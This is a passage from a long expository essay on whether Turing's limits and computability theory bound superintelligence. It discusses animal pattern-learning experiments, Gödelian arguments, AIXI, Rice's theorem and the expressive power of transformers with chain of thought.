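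A mouse would only have to look at three lamps and press a lever when the middle cell should be black at the next step. Rats can learn a simpler task, the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In what psychologists call negative patterning, rats get food for responding to a light alone or a tone alone, but not to both together, and they learn the difference. Aaronson doubted that rats could do even things this simple, and asked whether anyone could teach them XOR. Rule 110 has eight combinations of lamps to learn, so Salamon's mice would probably work, if very slowly.

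Rule 110 is one of several tiny systems with this power. Minsky's universal machine, with seven states and four symbols, has a table of 28 entries. Neary and Woods later found one with two states and four symbols, which needs only eight entries, though its tape has to start with a repeating pattern on each side of the input instead of blanks. In 2007 Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, won a $25,000 prize from Wolfram for a proof about a machine with two states and three symbols. Some logicians objected that his starting tape, which never repeats, might be doing part of the computation.

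The part of a universal system that follows the rules can therefore be almost trivial, so long as it has unlimited storage and someone sets up the storage correctly. The blogger niplav (2024) gives the extreme example of a tulip. If someone arranged its surroundings exactly right, the tulip could carry out any program by growing in the required directions, knocking some things over and lifting others with its roots. The human in niplav's comparison also depends on arranged surroundings, in this case a room with unlimited pens and paper. niplav concludes that the human needs much less exact arrangements, which is a difference of degree.

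Aaronson agreed with Salamon that the analogy between levels of intelligence and classes of computation was "Not all that strong", though perhaps stronger than she had suggested. He could believe that humans are universal in a sense in which rats and mice are not, because he thought that with humans, someone can "feed in an arbitrary program". In his view, circus bears are impressive, but humans are better suited to really absurd tasks, such as spending their lives hunched over a monitor.

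Unlike Salamon's mice, people can take new instructions into their own behaviour. A person can read the rules of an unfamiliar card game and be playing it ten minutes later, whereas nobody can explain a rule to a mouse, which needs long training for each new one. Aaronson's phrase doesn't quite identify this difference, because someone can also feed an arbitrary program to the mice, by writing it into the starting row. The difference makes a person a far more versatile clerk than a mouse, but that versatility isn't enough for the argument.

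### The dog and the Chinese room

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in a 2013 online comment on Aaronson's conjecture about the constant k. He accepted that a superintelligence would be a Turing machine and that a slowdown of 10^20 might be necessary, but he suspected that the argument proved too much. A well-trained, very fast and immortal dog could simulate Mathematica, Wolfram's mathematics software, so by the same reasoning a dog is capable of understanding integral calculus. Yudkowsky added that he didn't know whether Aaronson meant this, and that it would be uncharitable to assume so.

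The comparison with dogs is a problem for Aaronson whether or not simulating a mind is enough for understanding it. If it is enough, dogs could understand us, given the training and the time, so there was never a gap between dogs and humans that could recur between humans and AI. If it isn't, humans might be able to simulate an AI without understanding it, so Aaronson needs some other ability that humans have and dogs lack.

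Gwern raised a related objection to Greg Egan's claim that patience and a large notebook would be enough for us to understand any alien. Even if a human spent billions of years emulating a superintelligence step by step, Gwern wrote, "it is still not the human who understands, but the Chinese room". In this 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. Like the clerk who carries out a chess program by hand, he follows the rules perfectly without knowing what the symbols mean.

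Gwern's objection allows that the whole system of man, rule book and paper may understand Chinese, and holds only that the man doesn't. It therefore doesn't depend on what Searle meant to show, that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Aaronson's own views make the objection hard for him to reject. In his 2008 post he rejected Searle's position, and wrote that if machines ever demanded rights with originality, humor and wit, we would have to grant them. Someone who thinks a machine can have a mind should accept that the AI in the notebook can have one too. The understanding would then belong to that AI, and the person turning the pages would be its hardware.

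Deutsch's defenders already separate understanding from computing, so they need not dispute any of this. On their view, people understand things by inventing explanations and criticising them, and they can use tools to do this better. In an interview that niplav quotes, Deutsch argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that same computer to think just as fast.

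History gives this defence some support. Long multiplication is nearly hopeless in Roman numerals, but ten-year-olds do it with Indian ones. The new notation let people see how numbers work as well as store more of them, and nobody's brain had to change. Mice have never invented anything comparable, so a human with tools is quite unlike a mouse with a lever.

But tools sometimes give people an answer without the understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand the plan of the proof and trust the result, but nobody has all the cases in mind. If people attached ever faster computers to their brains, more of their work might be like this. Deutsch would then have to explain why the enlarged system's understanding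 counts as ours, when the understanding in Gwern's notebook doesn't.

### Whether animals go beyond finite-state patterns

Salamon and Aaronson were guessing about animals, but biologists had already begun testing some on formal patterns. A common test uses strings of n a's followed by n b's. No finite automaton can recognise this pattern for every n, so an animal that did would have something like a stack or a counter.

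In 2004 Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser tried this with cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. The a's were syllables in a woman's voice and the b's were syllables in a man's. One group of monkeys heard alternating strings, such as abab and ababab, which a finite automaton can recognise. The other group heard aabb and aaabbb. The next day the experimenters played new strings, some of which broke the pattern, and watched whether the monkeys turned towards the loudspeaker. The first group turned more often when a string broke the pattern. The second group showed no sign of noticing. Human students who listened for a few minutes could do both tasks.

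Two years later, Timothy Gentner and colleagues reported that starlings could succeed where the tamarins had failed. They built strings from two types of sound in starling song, rattles and warbles, and rewarded the birds for telling aabb from abab. Nine of eleven birds learned the difference, after roughly 10,000 to 50,000 trials. Some of the successful birds then sorted new strings correctly, including longer ones with three or four sounds of each type, and rejected strings such as aaaa and abba.

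An animal can pass such tests in simpler ways. A bird can tell aabb from abab by noticing whether the first two sounds match. In 2009 Caroline van Heijningen and colleagues found that zebra finches could also learn to tell the patterns apart, but follow-up tests suggested that the birds were relying on shortcuts of this kind. Gentner's extra strings ruled out several of these shortcuts, though a starling might still have compared the rough number of rattles with the number of warbles. People also took a shortcut when Pierre Perruchet and Arnaud Rey repeated the tamarin experiment with human adults. The listeners noticed the switch from high voices to low ones but not which syllable belonged with which.

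Even a perfect score wouldn't settle the formal question, because a finite automaton with ten states can recognise ab, aabb, aaabbb and aaaabbbb and reject every other string. It needs a start state, four states to count the a's, four to count down the b's, and one for strings that have already broken the pattern. No experiment can present strings of every length, so the important test is whether the animal extends the pattern to lengths it hasn't met, and how easily.

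Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues used a better design in 2020, in which the subjects had to produce patterns and keep track of pairs. The subjects were American adults, children aged three to five, three rhesus monkeys, and adults of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Brackets appeared in random places on a touchscreen, and the subjects learned to touch them in nested orders such as { ( ) } and { [ ] }. They then saw a new combination, the pairs ( ) and [ ]. Four brackets can come in 24 orders, and only two, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], are nested, so random touching would produce a nested order about 8% of the time. All the human groups tended to produce nested orders without further help, but the monkeys did so only after extra training.

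In 2022, Diana Liao and colleagues gave the same task to two carrion crows. The crows produced nested orders in about 40% of the trials with new combinations, roughly as often as the children and without the extra training the monkeys needed. They also produced nested orders with three pairs of brackets.

The comparison with 8% overstates this result. During training, opening brackets always came before closing ones. An animal that had learned only this would choose among four orders, two of them nested. The better evidence is that the crows produced nested orders more often than crossed ones, such as ( [ ) ]. But they could have done so without any idea of nesting. In training, the inner pair always came together, so an animal could have learned that ) follows ( and that ] follows [. If it touches [ and then (, it will touch ) next, and only ] remains, which completes a nested order.

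Rey and Joël Fagot argued in 2023 that associations of roughly this kind can explain the crows' results. Their earlier work supported this, because baboons that had learned only which shapes went together spontaneously produced nested orders. The three-pair trials are harder to explain by association, because after the first closing bracket the animal still has to put the other two in order. A tendency to deal with the most recent item first would help, although such a tendency is already a crude stack.

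Xinjian Jiang and colleagues showed in 2018 that macaques can also learn to touch a series of positions in reverse order, which requires a stack if the series can be any length. The monkeys extended the rule to longer series than they had practised, but only after very extensive training, whereas preschool children learned it much faster. In 2025 Chiara De Gregorio and colleagues described alarm calls of wild orangutans in which regular rhythms are nested inside slower ones, at three levels. A finite automaton can produce a fixed number of nested rhythms, so this finding doesn't show that orangutans can produce more than finite-state patterns.

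Humans are not far ahead in such tasks when they work in their heads. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English grammar, but most people can't make sense of it. The linguist Fred Karlsson collected 119 examples of repeated nesting in seven European languages. He found at most three levels in writing and almost no repeated nesting in speech. People have to use paper to work through deeper nesting than that.

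The experiments therefore don't reveal a level of computational power that separates humans from animals. Unaided, both are finite automata, and some animals can handle a little nesting. The clearest difference is in learning, since children pick up such rules quickly and from few examples.

### Gödel's theorem and minds above machines

Some philosophers place humans above Turing machines. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves this. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

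Suppose someone could list all the methods that a mathematician would accept for proving that a program never stops. We could then write a program, P, that takes the text of any program and uses these methods to search for a proof that the program would run forever if given its own text. P stops if it finds one. If P were given its own text and stopped, it would have found a proof that it never stops on that text, and the proof would be wrong. So if the methods are reliable, P runs forever on its own text, and the methods can't prove that it does. But the mathematician has just seen that it does. Lucas and Penrose conclude that no list of methods, and so no machine, captures everything that mathematicians can see to be true. Penrose thinks that the brain must use some unknown physics that combines quantum theory and gravity.

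The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that P runs forever if the methods are reliable, and a machine that uses the same methods can prove this too. To prove that P runs forever without that condition, she would have to know that the methods never lead to a false result, which requires at least that they never contradict one another. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960 in reply to a similar argument that others had suggested. Nobody has a list of all the methods a mathematician would accept, and such a list would probably be too long for anyone to be sure it contained no contradiction.

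Great logicians have been wrong about much shorter lists. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were plainly true until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Two of Church's students, Kleene and Barkley Rosser, found a contradiction in the system that the lambda calculus came from.

Lucas answered that human inconsistency is more like an occasional malfunction. People correct a contradiction when they discover it, whereas in an inconsistent formal system any statement can be proved. But a programmer can write a program that drops a rule when it leads to a contradiction. Turing had already said in 1947 that the theorems apply to a machine that never makes mistakes, and that they don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't meant to be infallible.

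Penrose offered a second argument in 1994 that was meant to avoid the problem. In it, a mathematician supposes that she is a particular machine, and a contradiction follows from this and her belief that her own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that if she holds this belief with unshakeable certainty, it leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. The contradiction is therefore no reason for her to reject the idea that she is a machine.

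In 1951, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. He hoped the first was true, but he didn't think his theorem had proved it.

In *Hypercomputation*, an interview on the Multiverses podcast, Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues that people already solve problems that no Turing machine can. His main example is deciding whether two programs with different code compute the same function. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, and the problem ranks slightly above the halting problem in the hierarchy of oracle machines, but he says software developers deal with it all the time.

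Developers can tell in some cases whether two programs compute the same function. But suppose one program answers yes to every even number above 2. Another searches for two prime numbers that add up to the number it is given, and answers yes if it finds them and no if there are none. The two programs compute the same function only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised this question in 1742, and nobody has answered it. To count as a hypercomputer, a developer would need a method that gives the right answer for every pair of programs, and people are very far from having one. Bringsjord himself mentions that DARPA, the American military's research agency, turned to crowdsourcing because too few people could prove programs correct, and that this didn't work very well.

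He also finds it odd that minds confined to the computable functions should be able to prove so much about the uncomputable ones, which are infinitely more numerous in Cantor's sense. But a proof about uncomputable functions is a finite series of finite statements, and a computer can search for such proofs or check them. Boyer and Moore's program proved that no program solves the halting problem, and it didn't have to compute an uncomputable function to do so.

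Bringsjord's third complaint is that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines since he was a student around 1980, and that a scientific prediction can't stay unconfirmed forever. Failed forecasts would be evidence that the problem is hard or that the researchers were too confident, not that brains compute uncomputable functions. The interviewer for Multiverses observes that accepting Bringsjord's view means accepting that the mind works by laws we know nothing about.

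If minds exceeded Turing machines, the effect on Aaronson's argument would be mixed. An AI on an ordinary computer would lack something we have. But the brain would be a physical hypercomputer, so the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false, and engineers might one day use the same physics to build something even more powerful.

### Wiedermann's infinite hierarchy of minds

In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann (2012) describes an infinite hierarchy of minds beyond Turing machines, then argues that it won't give us superintelligence. He notes that a mind interacts with its surroundings, changes over generations and has no fixed time at which it must finish, whereas Turing's machine receives all its input at the start. He models a developing mind as an endless series of finite automata. At any one time, the mind is a single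 automaton that reads a stream of inputs and produces a stream of actions. When the mind's design changes, a new automaton takes over and keeps some of the old one's states.

Each automaton is finite, but the series has extra power because there may be no rule that generates it. Wiedermann shows that such a series is equivalent to a Turing machine with "advice", an extra string of symbols that depends only on how much input the machine has read so far. The advice can be uncomputable.

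For example, advice can solve the halting problem. The advice for length n describes whichever program and input, each of length n, run the longest before stopping. The machine runs that program on that input, counts the steps, then runs the program in question for the same number of steps. If the program in question hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Longer advice lets a machine solve more problems, so there are infinitely many levels of computational power, some of them above humans.

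Davis's complaint about uncomputable inputs fully applies here, because the advice already contains the answers. Wiedermann concedes that in practice nobody can harness the extra power to solve a particular uncomputable problem, since his proof shows only that the right advice exists. He also argues that evolution and chance encounters change a mind in ways that no algorithm specifies, but this isn't enough to support his case, because an unpredictable change need not be correct.

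He also proposes a limit for human-level minds, a class called Σ₂ (sigma-two). It contains questions of the form "is there a number x such that, for every number y, some checkable statement about x and y is true?" A machine with a halting oracle can confirm any yes answer by trying each x in turn. He bases part of his case on a model called the red-green Turing machine, which never stops but may change its answer. It is green when it accepts and red when it rejects, and only the colour it finally settles on counts. To judge whether a program stops, it starts red, runs the program, and turns green if the program stops. The final colour is always correct, but while the machine is red, an observer cannot know whether that colour is final, and so never has a reliable answer that the program runs forever.

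Wiedermann presents the Σ₂ limit as a thesis, not a theorem. It is only an upper bound, so human-level minds could be much weaker. His own account of how mathematicians work suggests that they are. He thinks mathematicians search known results for pieces they can adapt and combine, sometimes over generations, until somebody puts the right pieces together. An ordinary program can carry out that kind of search.

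Wiedermann uses the busy beaver problem to show that faster computers won't take us above the limit. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states and two symbols can take before stopping, among those that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that the record for five states, 47,176,870 steps, can't be beaten. For six states Wiedermann cites a figure of more than 10^2879. The maximum grows faster than any computable function of k, so no steady increase in computing power can keep pace with it. He concludes that future AIs will solve the problems that humans can solve in principle, only much faster and more reliably.

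This is close to Aaronson's conclusion, but it depends on what Wiedermann means by superintelligence. He reserves the word for minds that can solve problems humans couldn't solve even in principle. By that definition, an AI wouldn't be superintelligent even if it settled in an afternoon every question that mathematicians would otherwise have settled in the next million years.

### Which sense of "universal" the inference needs

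Wiedermann notes that we can model a bacterium with a Turing machine, but this doesn't give the bacterium the power of a Turing machine, because it has no unlimited tape. The same objection applies to anyone who calls the brain Turing-complete. An unlimited tape would make the brain universal, but it would do the same for a bacterium, or at least for Salamon's engineered one.

Michael Vassar, another of Aaronson's readers in 2008, pointed out that universality might even divide humans from one another, since most people who have ever lived never learned to work through a written program. He asked whether they were like dogs, and Aaronson like a Jupiter brain, because Aaronson knew some mathematics that they didn't. The reply is that those people could have learned. If so, the relevant measure is what a human can come to understand with good teaching.

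That range is far wider than any other animal's. niplav suspects that humans have some kind of generality that other things lack, or have much less of, but thinks it is weaker than Turing-completeness and knows of no exact definition. Aaronson's conclusion holds only if a reasonably intelligent human could be taught to understand any idea that any possible mind could have. Human success so far is poor evidence for this, because nearly everything people have learned from a teacher came from another human, and so was already something a human could understand.

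The theory of computation does not support the idea that learning has a ceiling like the one for simulation. Salamon suggested several other ways to measure intelligence, including how quickly and accurately a system approximates Solomonoff induction. This is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. No machine can carry out the method exactly, because that would require determining which programs stop, but some machines can approximate it better than others.

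On this measure there is no universal machine, just as there is none among finite automata. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the digit it didn't predict. The program gets every digit of this sequence wrong, but a second program that contains a copy of the first can get every digit right. In 2006 the AI researcher Shane Legg proved more generally that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

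A human or Yudkowsky's dog could predict the sequence perfectly if given the second program to work through step by step.

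## What the ceiling rules out for superintelligence

No program can learn to predict every sequence, so computers can't have that kind of unlimited intelligence. But people who call superintelligence "unbounded" may mean several things, and Turing's limit has little bearing on most of them.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

| Claim about a superintelligence | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| It computes functions that no Turing machine can | The physical Church-Turing thesis, if true |
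| No human could understand its thinking, even with unlimited time | Nothing that anyone has proved |
| Its speed and memory grow without limit | Physics, but only at levels far above the brain's |
| It outperforms humanity at practical tasks by an ever larger margin | Physics, and the fact that some tasks have a best possible result |

Turing's limit applies directly only to the claim about uncomputable functions. Aaronson tried to extend it to the claim about human understanding, but doing so also requires assuming that anyone who can simulate a mind can come to understand it.

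No AI can beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts also leads to a draw. In medicine or engineering, though, nobody has shown that people are close to the best possible result.

The best-known predictions of superintelligence don't depend on uncomputable functions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected it to design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. His definition sets only a minimum level of practical performance.

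Vernor Vinge came closer to the claim about understanding in his 1993 essay on the singularity, where he distinguished a mind that is faster than ours from one that is better in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years, suggesting that speed isn't enough, the opposite of what Aaronson argued in 2008. But a better mind in Vinge's sense could still be an ordinary program.

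Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that by 2045 machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of his day, which is an enormous but finite factor. Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the dog shows that he accepts that a superintelligence would be a Turing machine.

In a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete, Yudkowsky described growth without limit. He supposed that AIs do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, because the AIs now think twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times. Taken literally, this is the accelerating Turing machine again, with the same physical problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with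 first discussing such growth in 1985, and points out that in real systems something slows it down long before it becomes infinite.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in at most about a tenth of the time. They still assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list the halting problem, the speed of light and the time that experiments take among its limits. They admit that such limits hardly help predict whether an AI could cure ageing.

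### An ideal agent that no computer can run

The theoretical maximum of intelligence, on one well-known definition, does lie beyond Turing's limit. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an imaginary agent that extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step, it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and gives more weight to shorter programs.
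2. It drops the programs that its observations contradict.
3. It works out how much reward each possible action would lead to under each remaining program, assuming that it goes on to act as well as possible.
4. It takes the action with the highest weighted average, observes what happens and starts again.

No agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments are given more weight. Hutter and Shane Legg use this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. A specialised program may still do better than AIXI at a particular task.

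Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the original version of AIXI, which plans for an unlimited future, is not limit computable. They had hoped it would at least meet this standard, which requires only that some program keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, like the red-green machine in Wiedermann's argument. Because it doesn't, even a Turing machine with a halting oracle couldn't run it.

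One cause is that when two actions are equally good, a program that calculates their values more and more precisely may never establish that they are equal, so it may never choose between them. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Another cause is that the original formula counts only futures that go on forever, and it is very hard to tell which programs will produce output forever. A formula that also counts the rewards the agent receives before a program stops producing output solves this problem. With both changes, AIXI is limit computable, though still not computable.

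Much of the difficulty comes from the agent not knowing the rules of its environment. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that knows the rules of a computable environment can calculate a nearly optimal action in finite time. For any fixed lifetime, a computer could also follow a large enough table listing AIXI's best action in every situation. But no program can produce the right table for every lifetime, just as no program can correctly answer every halting question.

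AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and an environment that contains AIXI isn't computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* recommends a "reflective" version that avoids this problem, and the 2025 paper notes that a program making random choices can approximate that version.

AIXI therefore shows that no computer can be perfectly intelligent in this sense. It doesn't show how close a computer can get, and since humans also fall short of AIXI, it gives no reason to expect AI to stop near human level.

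### Predictors too powerful to prove

Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that does the job. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he shows that, as a consequence, powerful predictors exist but mathematicians can't prove how powerful they are.

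To learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate, a predictor needs the number of such programs that keep producing digits forever. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have produced enough digits to predict the next one, then copies one that matches the sequence so far. Eventually it stops making mistakes. The number takes only about n bits to write down, but no general method can calculate it. The person in the box who guessed that 613 of 1,000 programs stop used the same trick.

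Suppose someone could prove that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor. Legg estimates that this program would need perhaps about 1,000 bits. The predictor's own complexity would then be only about 1,000 bits, but his theorem requires about a million. So no such proof exists. Legg concludes that, beyond a certain point, researchers have to develop general predictors mainly by experiment.

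Another of Legg's results makes this a much less serious obstacle to superintelligence than it sounds. A single short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all n beyond some point. For the 300th digit, that limit is about 10^90 steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take more steps to compute than any natural process is likely to perform. But the short program is far too slow to use, so the main problem for real predictors is speed.

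### Why nobody can check every program

Another limit applies to anyone trying to predict what an AI will do. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever send a dangerous command. To find out whether some program p stops, we could write a new program that runs p without sending anything and then sends the command. The new program sends the command if and only if p stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

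Rice's theorem also applies to a superintelligence, so it can't have a method that correctly judges every possible design for its successor. But neither people nor AIs need to check every program. A cautious checker can reject any program it can't verify. An engineer can write a program together with a proof of its safety, or limit a program to a million steps and run it to see what it does. These methods may reject many good programs or take too long, and nobody has a suitable proof for a system as large as a modern AI. Rice's theorem doesn't explain why checking a particular AI is so hard, because it only rules out a method that works for every program.

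### Where language models stand

Theorists have worked out more about the computational power of language models than of any other AI systems. Nearly all language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token by a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on information from other tokens. The model then produces one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

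A longer text gives each layer of a transformer more work, but each layer does its work in parallel, and the number of layers stays the same. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that this makes a transformer more like a shallow circuit than like the machines on the traditional ladder. Under realistic limits on precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

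TC⁰ is more powerful than finite automata in some ways but probably less powerful in others, which would mean it isn't a step between them and Turing machines. Shallow circuits can count, so they can check for n a's followed by n b's, which no finite automaton can do. But suppose someone lines up five different cups and repeatedly swaps pairs of them. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track the cups through any number of swaps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) reports that theorists widely believe this kind of problem is outside TC⁰. If they are right, a transformer that answers at once can't track the cups through a long enough series of swaps.

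Writing down intermediate steps removes the difficulty. After each swap, the model can write the new arrangement, and the next step then depends only on that arrangement and the next swap. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines a separate class of problems for each rate at which the number of steps may grow. The main results so far are:

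| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, but nothing that needs much more memory than the input takes up |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can |

The results for log n and n steps come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also credits them with the result about P.

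Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps, which records the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. The attention mechanism finds the symbol on the current square by looking back to the last step at which the machine was there. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls the work of Pérez and colleagues fundamental, and describes another proof in which a transformer simulates the networks that Siegelmann and Sontag studied.

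Pérez and colleagues assumed numbers of unlimited precision, as Siegelmann and Sontag did. Merrill and Sabharwal only need the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Twenty bits, for example, can number a million steps. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), Li and Wang were the first to prove Turing-completeness with a fixed number of bits.

A real language model, however, can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that Li and Wang's proof needs a window that grows with the memory required, and that most of the other proofs also rely on a growing window. They argue that such proofs describe a series of ever larger models, not a single model that someone could use. With a fixed model, its power depends on what happens when the text no longer fits:

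- If the model replaces the older text with a short summary, as some programming assistants do, the whole system is only a finite automaton. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens, it has about 10^5,000,000 possible windows, but that number is still fixed.
- If the model reads from the front of a long queue, removes one token at each step and adds one to the end, it is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to its input. The queue can't grow, because the model never adds more than it removes.
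- If the model can add two tokens at a step, or can read and write an outside memory of unlimited size, the system can be Turing-complete.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a transformer of limited precision is not Turing-complete by itself but becomes so when it controls a separate memory. A language model with access to files is therefore Turing-complete in the same sense as a laptop, whose design also works with any amount of added memory.

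Cui and colleagues add that if the surrounding software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does, even if it produces nonsense.

### Turing-complete and incompetent

A Turing-complete system can run any program, but it doesn't necessarily have a useful one. A new computer can in principle do a large company's accounts, but someone has to write the software first. A transformer gets the equivalent of its software from training, and the proofs of its power show only that suitable settings exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results don't imply that a model can learn to use its written steps well. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* concludes that a transformer with random settings and a limited chain of thought would have zero probability of having the full power in question.

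In a 2022 study, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 simple tasks, using strings of at most 40 symbols, and then tested them on strings of up to 500. Transformers failed on the longer strings even for some tasks that a finite automaton can do, such as checking whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. Only networks with an added stack or tape did well on the tasks that call for one. The study shows that a network can match all its training examples without learning the rule behind them. But these networks were small and answered without writing any steps, so we can't infer much about today's models from the results.

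Reliability is another problem, which the theorems leave out because Turing machines never make mistakes. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications. Someone who gets each one right 99.9% of the time and never checks has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting them all right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that models have trouble keeping track of changing information even though their design is Turing-complete, and suggests that better prompts or training might help.

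A system can also be very competent without being Turing-complete. A chess program that runs in fixed memory and always moves within a minute is not Turing-complete, but it can beat every human player. Turing-completeness is therefore a poor measure of intelligence.

### Is general intelligence a threshold?

Some people nevertheless expect intelligence to have a threshold of its own. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. He compares this to Turing-completeness, which a system also either has or lacks. He thinks humans can understand any system because we can group many details into a single new concept, such as treating many traders as a market, and then reason about that concept by its own rules. He treats limits on memory and speed as quantitative differences that pen and paper can partly make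 up for.

This is close to Deutsch's view, but Ruthenis draws a much more alarming conclusion. He thinks all general minds are equally general but can differ greatly in computing power and skill. An AI that crossed the threshold with far more computing power than it needed might therefore surpass us almost at once. So someone can believe that humans have reached the top level of understanding and still expect machines on the same level to overwhelm us.

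Ruthenis placed the language models of the time below the threshold. If you tell such a model that an invented word stands for −1 and ask it for 3 plus that word, it answers 2. He thought the model was filling in the blanks of a procedure it had learned in training, and that models did everything this way, with a huge stock of procedures but no means of inventing new ones. But he admitted that a large enough stock of procedures is very hard to tell apart from general intelligence.

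Ruthenis's analogy shows that sharp thresholds are possible, but not that intelligence has one. A finite control and an expandable memory are enough for Turing-completeness, and computers have had both for decades without becoming generally intelligent. His argument therefore needs some further ability that people have and those computers lack. A good candidate is using a new idea without practice, as people do when they play an unfamiliar game after only reading its rules. But people vary in how well they do this, and it may depend on years of experience with other games, so it looks more like a matter of degree than a threshold.

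Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that intelligence has a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so one reasonable weighting might rank an AI above a person and another below. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we don't see in people. An AI may solve problems that no person can and then make a mistake that no child would make. They don't count such mistakes as proof of low intelligence, since optical illusions fool humans too.

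If they are right, the prediction that AI will be as far above us as we are above dogs has no exact meaning. Steven Pinker made a similar objection to Aaronson in 2022. He argued that Einstein was brilliant at physics but naive about world politics, so an Einstein running a thousand times faster would just propose a world government sooner.

These are good reasons to distrust a single number for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, because its weights depend on the choice of universal machine used to measure program length. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. If an AI were better than every human at research, engineering, business and politics, it would hardly matter how anyone weighted these tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it more likely that humans will keep an advantage in some things, but that is a forecast, and it doesn't follow from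 the lack of a single scale.

### Mathematics that nobody has read

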